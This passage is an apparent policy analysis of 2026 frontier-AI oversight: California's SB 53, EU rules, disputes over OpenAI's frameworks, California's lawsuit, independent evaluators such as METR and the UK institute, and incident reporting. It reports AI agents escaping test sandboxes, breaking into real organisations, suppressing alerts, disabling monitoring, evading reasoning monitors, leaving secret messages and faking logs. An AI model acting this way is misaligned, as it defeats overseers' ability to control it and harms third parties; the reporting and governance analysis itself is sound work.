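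The EU's safety rules cover more models than the states' rules because the EU's threshold is ten times lower (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. The safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice describes how to meet them. A signatory gives the AI Office its full framework, and normally a detailed report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. It has to publish summaries of these documents only if and to the extent that this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

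The AI Office can therefore see information that California officials do not routinely receive, such as a company's full reasoning for considering a model's risks acceptable. Developers can also give it details that would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders cannot judge whether the AI Office asked the right questions, and they may get less information under the EU rules than under California's. Companies that operate in both places often write one public document for both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

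Companies can also separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. OpenAI still has its Preparedness Framework, which it says covers practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues graded the older document because it was more comprehensive. A company with two documents can leave its more ambitious promises out of the one a court might enforce, so readers have to check which document a promise appears in.

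### "Trust but verify" and its critics

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for Governor Gavin Newsom, which based its principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Because AI changes so fast, lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check their claims, and lawmakers use the results to write better rules later.

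Recent experience gives this argument some support. By September 2026, Anthropic had found one of its manipulation tests too easy to be informative. If a law had required that test two years earlier, every developer would now have to run it and publish an uninformative score.

SB 53's provisions for verification are less developed. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough". The statute supports the main objection. It forbids false statements and lets the attorney general sue over them, but it does not provide for routine inspections or audits that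 would reveal them.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also identify decisions that could make the law much stronger or weaker in practice, such as how detailed the frameworks have to be and which companies they should cover. The two sides agree on the law's main weakness but differ over whether a law with that weakness is a good model for others. New York and Illinois have both followed SB 53, although Illinois added audits.

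The Carnegie report was written partly by people who helped design the approach it describes, so it is not an outside evaluation, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its authors, co-led the California report and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is now at OpenAI, and another author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. According to the report, they did the work before changing jobs.

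On 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report came out, Newsom proposed going further than SB 53. His plan would set baseline safety standards, require third-party oversight, let the state shut down AI systems in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The baseline standards would be the biggest change from SB 53, because companies could no longer comply by writing easy rules for themselves and following them.

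### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model misbehaving on its own, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

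OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

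A company's framework does little to constrain a release if the company can decide what the framework means in the same document that announces the release. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and an honest misreading might not protect the company.

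In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each category except manipulation.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers in any category for its major releases since May (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because that category is missing from the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI did apply. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and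 a newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements.

For cybersecurity, the missing tier makes little practical difference because readers can work it out by comparing the two frameworks. OpenAI announced that Astra was "Critical" under the older framework, and Tier 3 in the newer one has almost the same definition.

Loss of control is more serious. OpenAI defines tier 2 partly by a model's ability to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. In the sabotage tests in Astra's system card, the model sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. Those results are relevant to tier 2, but OpenAI does not say whether it thinks Astra reached that tier, or what extra safeguards would follow if it did.

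The wording of the framework gives OpenAI some defence. The company promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But it also says, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. If OpenAI carried out that review for Astra, SB 53 requires a public summary of the assessment and its results; otherwise, OpenAI may have failed to follow its own framework. Its best defence would be that the tests in the system card already amount to the required summary, and no court has ruled on how specific a summary has to be.

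### California's lawsuit

California's action against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), published at the end of that month, noted that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued on 16 November.

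On its cover page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested dangerous models under strict control, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 was written to address similar questions, but the older laws offer remedies that it does not. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

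The complaint also allows a rare comparison between what a company published and what it told investigators. OpenAI acknowledged to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The larger count also came from OpenAI, so it may be incomplete. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

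OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. A spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Some of the state's case draws on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Other developers may conclude that candour is legally risky, but the gap between 27 and 80 would be more awkward for OpenAI to explain in court than anything it chose to publish.

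### Safety results for Chinese models

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

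The count covers only published tests, and the companies may have tested many of these models in private. It also weights a small variant of an existing model the same as a new flagship, and it starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published dangerous-capability tests. Counting only flagship models since 2025 would allow a fairer comparison with the system cards of American companies.

Even so, companies published launch-day results for very few models (nine of 857), and nothing stopped them from publishing more. The nine companies include Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax and Z.ai, which did (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI). Stelling and colleagues listed MiniMax and Z.ai among the six signatories that had published no framework.

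## Testing and verification by outsiders

SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections, and the Illinois audits do not start until 2028. Most outsiders who check a developer's safety claims therefore do so with the developer's permission. They may run their own tests on a model, review the developer's evidence, or audit whether the developer followed its own rules.

| What the outsider does | Access needed | What the result can support |
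|---|---|---|
| Runs tests | The model, without its safeguards if the test measures ability | A statement about what that version did under those conditions |
| Reviews evidence | The developer's full report and, ideally, the data behind it | A judgement on whether the evidence justifies the developer's conclusion |
| Audits compliance | Internal records and staff, over a period of time, and a rule clear enough to break | A finding that the company did or did not follow its rule |

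Tests run by outsiders produce evidence that the developer did not select. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 11% to 35%. That range applies only to these test conditions, not to customers' use of the model.

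A government tester can also compare different developers' models, which a developer can't do if it tests only its own. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 across frontier models.

Most outsiders get much less access than the institute. They usually have only the public interface that paying customers use, and rarely see training data, code or documentation, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a news item about a new organisation that sets standards for AI audits. The public interface is enough to test a product's safeguards, but not the underlying model's abilities.

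A reviewer starts from the developer's argument and looks for gaps in it, but may never learn of an unfavourable result that the developer left out. The document can also change during the review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version. In May, METR (2026) again published two versions of a review, this time of Anthropic's argument about automated AI research. Each came with an appendix on how the two versions differed, so readers could tell which text METR was judging.

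Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and reported three break-ins to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts, that found nothing else as serious.

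An audit could settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could check whether anyone reviewed the loss-of-control tiers before the company released Astra. The records would not show whether OpenAI had put the tiers in the right place, and the auditor would struggle to show that the company had broken a promise to use them "where appropriate and practicable".

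The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, describes outside assessment more modestly, as a way to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's expertise. A company could get all three from an evaluator with no right to contradict it in public.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. Independence depends mainly on who pays, who chooses the tests, how long access lasts, and who can edit or block the findings.

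In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply evaluators to work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to avoid alarming them.

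An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the initial money. No single company could then cut off an evaluator's income after a bad review. The evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, which may matter more when a finding reflects badly on every developer.

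Outside evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they test. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

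The point about revocable access is hard to answer. Gyges's point about social ties, made in September, is weaker now because METR has since publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. That criticism still does not show how a reviewer without such ties would have judged the same material.

The choice of tests can decide what an evaluator finds, though it often gets less attention than funding. The UK institute designed its own exercise for Mythos 5, but OpenAI limited the independent analysis of the Hugging Face breach to a single week, which left out the earlier warning signs.

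The terms of publication vary even between reviews by the same evaluator of the same developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published two weeks later on different terms. Between the two reviews, Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

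| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact |
| Review of automated research, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |
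| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Access comparable to an employee's | No veto |

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to set a baseline for such terms in its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing any vulnerabilities they find during an independent evaluation.

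Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce normally tells the developer about a security flaw first. If the system is already public, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay because the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. For flaws in a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive users, Transluce decides case by case whether advance notice would help.

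The policy allows Transluce to sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for privileged access, even if the agreement prevents it from following its usual practice. Transluce promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as such an agreement allows. An evaluator can therefore have the disclosure policy that AEF-1 requires and still be under a contract that limits what it publishes. Such contracts are most likely with the deepest access, so readers need to know the terms of each engagement as well as the evaluator's general policy. Requirement 5.4 covers publication but not who pays or who picks the tests. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

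### The UK institute and Claude Mythos 5.1

The UK's AI Security Institute can test models before release only if the developers agree. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had skipped this step. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, adds that comparable American organisations got access.

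In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The company had some reason for caution, since in June the US had temporarily banned foreign users from the previous generation, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over concerns that people could get around the safeguards.

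On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave the reason as "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment. It is not certain that this request led to the decision on Mythos 5.1, though the official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release, perhaps because American officials had already finished testing it.

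By then, Anthropic had twice declined within a month to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). British officials avoided a public quarrel. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model, while the Cabinet Office said the institute continued to "collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in the UK that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

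The institute could presumably still examine Fable 5.1, but it would have learned little about what the same model could do without Fable's stricter safeguards. That is a serious gap for a model that Anthropic designed partly for cybersecurity work.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access after all, following talks with the US. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute lost and regained its access within about six weeks, without any change in British law.

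### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's August Risk Report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. In their October review of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues said their best guess was that this conclusion was right, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training of the models to behave well.

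This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees" suggests. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the conclusion stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by the time the review came out. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

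The reviewers based part of their criticism on examples that Anthropic included in the internal version of the report but left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Redaction made the report more reassuring as well as less detailed, though Anthropic may not have intended this. A description of how a monitor failed is useful to anyone who wants to evade it, so safety evidence about failures is especially likely to be redacted. A company that removes only dangerous details, in good faith, can still publish a favorable selection of the evidence.

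Even readers who trust METR know only which conclusion the hidden examples support, not how many there are or how serious they were. Another expert might consider the same examples minor. Anthropic could have kept even this much from the public, because the October terms gave it a veto.

In the November review, METR could at least tell readers whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, similarly states that, except where METR notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such statements place very little burden on a company and let readers know whether they are seeing the full basis for a conclusion or only part of it.

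In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Even with extensive access to internal data, METR could not say definitively whether they had. The wording of the threshold, the quality of the evidence or both may explain this.

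### Whether the evidence has to be public

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, believes that talk of auditing and verification is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to test it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. A good score on an alignment benchmark is also hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

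Investors can rely on an auditor's short opinion of a company's accounts without seeing every invoice, because accountants broadly agree on what the opinion means and how to reach it. An AI evaluator who signs a similar opinion about loss of control is mostly reporting a personal judgement. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence.

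Cotra expects developers to benefit as well as the public. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed safety information in private, so they learn mainly from one another's papers, system cards and risk reports, which rarely contain enough detail to copy a method. Scientists outside the companies could also help write standards. They could suffer in a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Published evidence would also expose weak evaluators and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

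One reason for confidential review is to prevent misuse. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It prefers to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold hazardous biological or cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks, according to a summary by UK AISI. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them.

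A company is also likely to show more to an evaluator who has agreed to keep secrets than to one who has promised to publish everything. The October review would have been less critical of Anthropic's monitoring if METR had been able to read only the public report.

Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible because staff time is limited and intellectual property needs protection. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, has an appendix on its methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. The disagreement is narrower than it appears and depends on the kind of evidence. Few people would publish a working jailbreak, but a count of a monitor's misses, with a severity rating for each, would give an attacker very little and would have given readers in October much of the information they needed.

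Disclosing training methods is harder. Cotra wants developers to describe how they train models to behave well in enough detail for rivals to try the methods themselves, but Anthropic lists training information among the things it needs to protect. Some methods probably improve both a model's safety and its commercial value, and a company has little reason to share those unless its competitors must do the same. In the long term, Cotra wants shared technical standards enforced across the industry and internationally, but the evidence is meant to come before the standards.

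### The Commons committee's proposals

On 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan announced the restored access, a House of Commons committee began hearing evidence on AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first session with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the AI Security Institute and government officials.

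The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British rules and makes recommendations on each. One is the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models. The committee praises the AI Security Institute's work but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

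Another gap is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Cotra's objection applies here, since a verifier needs something definite to check. The committee partly answers it by putting the absence of defined harms and risk thresholds first on its list. It wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. If ministers set a threshold, an evaluator could compare a model with that instead of with one the developer had set for itself, though someone would still have to work out how to measure the risk.

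The committee also wants evidence of safety before release and a power to restrict or halt deployment. Access alone would change little, because under the present arrangements the institute could find a serious danger in a model and tell the developer, who could still release it.

British law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most large developers would find that hard to ignore. But the condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 in September, when Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. The UK would still need Washington's cooperation on such models. The committee includes international agreement among the five approaches it thinks the government may have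 to combine.

The government normally replies to select committee reports within two months, so its response to the 18 November report is due by mid-January 2027. Until then, its position is the one Narayan gave in October, when he said he was "very confident" that the UK would be able to test the latest models.

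## Channels for reporting incidents, flaws and misconduct

Even a government with a legal right to test models needs another way to learn about failures that happen outside its tests. It usually has to rely on the developer, an outside researcher or an employee to report them.

| Sender and recipient | What is reportable | Deadline | Who sees the report | What protects the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
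| Company to regulator (under SB 53) | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State officials | Exemption from the public records law |
| Company to public | Whatever the company chooses | None | Anyone | Very little |
| Outside researcher to company | Flaws in a model or product | Set by the researcher's or the company's policy | The developer, and often the public later | A safe harbour, if the developer offers one |
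| Employee to authority (under SB 53) | Breaches of the law and, for some employees, catastrophic risks | None | Officials or senior staff | A legal ban on retaliation |

### California's incident rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police or another public safety agency instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

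The report can be very short. The state's reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may, but need not, file an amended report. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office has to review only developers' reports.

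These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Anonymity will be difficult in such a small industry. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Readers may easily guess which company was involved if the office describes a single incident in any detail, but they will learn little from the report if the details are removed.

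SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

| What SB 53 makes reportable | Whether the breach fits |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
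| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No, because the damage was far below the law's threshold |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The first row means that if a thief copied the weights of a leading model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was injured as a result.

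### Why the 2026 agent incidents fell outside the rule

The Hugging Face breach was one of several similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into three organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed a comparable incident soon afterwards. California did not require any of these disclosures, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

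*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition of a critical safety incident to the public evidence on the OpenAI case available that month. New York and Illinois define the term in the same way, so the analysis applies to all three states. Only the fourth kind of incident could cover the breach, and it has three conditions.

The first condition is that the model used deception against its developer. OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may have just used every available means to finish the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

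The second condition excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the whole OpenAI test as excluded, but the wording is narrower. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had designed the test to make the models deceive the company or attack a real business.

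The third condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that a breach with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of the mass harm described in SB 53. One counterargument is that the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the routes to catastrophe. But most improvements in a model's abilities could raise that risk to some extent, and the law does not define how large an increase is material.

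Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI's technical report and an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research came out about two weeks later. According to Mission Local, the outside analysis found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. This is much stronger evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had in July, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

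This sequence illustrates their main objection to the law. To know whether it must report an incident, a developer first has to decide whether the incident involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe. Often it can decide this only after a thorough investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt.

A related weakness is that the deadline runs from discovery, which SB 53 does not define. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when its staff understand what an alert means. A company that monitors its models poorly may then have more time to report than one that monitors them well.

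### How the EU's duty differs

EU providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Act requires them to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers a single death and serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

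The safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice adds reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. A signatory whose model is involved in an incident normally has to send a first report within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, and 10 days if someone has died.

The agent incidents fit these European rules much more easily than they fit SB 53, because a serious breach can be reportable under the European rules even if nobody is hurt and the model deceives no one. The main uncertainty is whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company is still testing, since the Act exempts research.

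In Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a European Commission official says that both companies privately told the Commission about the incidents before publishing anything. The official did not describe these briefings as formal incident reports, so it is unclear whether either company thought the law required them.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI added to its first report of the breach as its review went on. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and that its review had found a few more accounts entered this way in other tests. The company kept the dated updates on the same page, so readers could see how its report had changed.

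Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It identified three incidents the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April.

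Without Anthropic's search, those organisations might never have learned what had happened. Anthropic found the incidents only because a competitor had disclosed one first, which is a good argument for publishing such accounts. So a developer that has reported no incidents may not have looked for any.

OpenAI called the breach unprecedented and accepted that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during tests and its internal monitoring. Anthropic was more optimistic about its own incidents, which it considered closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It stressed that its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of isolation. The distinction is relevant to the risk, but in one case Anthropic's model continued the attack after recognising that the target was real, a detail that a short report to a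 regulator could easily have left out.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The independent analysis in August provided some of them, but Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

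Companies also take a legal risk when they volunteer information, as OpenAI has found in California's lawsuit over the breach. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a largely voluntary system, the companies that reveal most attract the most scrutiny. A reporting duty would reduce that disadvantage because less forthcoming competitors would have to report too.

### Proposals to widen the rule

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving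 threats and needs".

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report any incident that would change how officials or the public understand the risks. These incidents would include unexpected behaviour, security failures and signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking. Developers would report the theft of a model or loss of control over it even if no harm followed.

A broader definition would also mean more work for developers. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports and longer deadlines for less urgent incidents. If rapid reporting would interfere with fixing a problem, the developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account afterwards, or when officials ask for one. They also want an agency to have the power to adjust the definition and investigate serious cases.

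The Office of Emergency Services sees its role more narrowly. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable for a stolen laptop or an ordinary data breach, but less convincing when an AI agent leaves a test and attacks another company, because the law is mainly meant to help the state track risks from frontier models.

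### The European Commission's response

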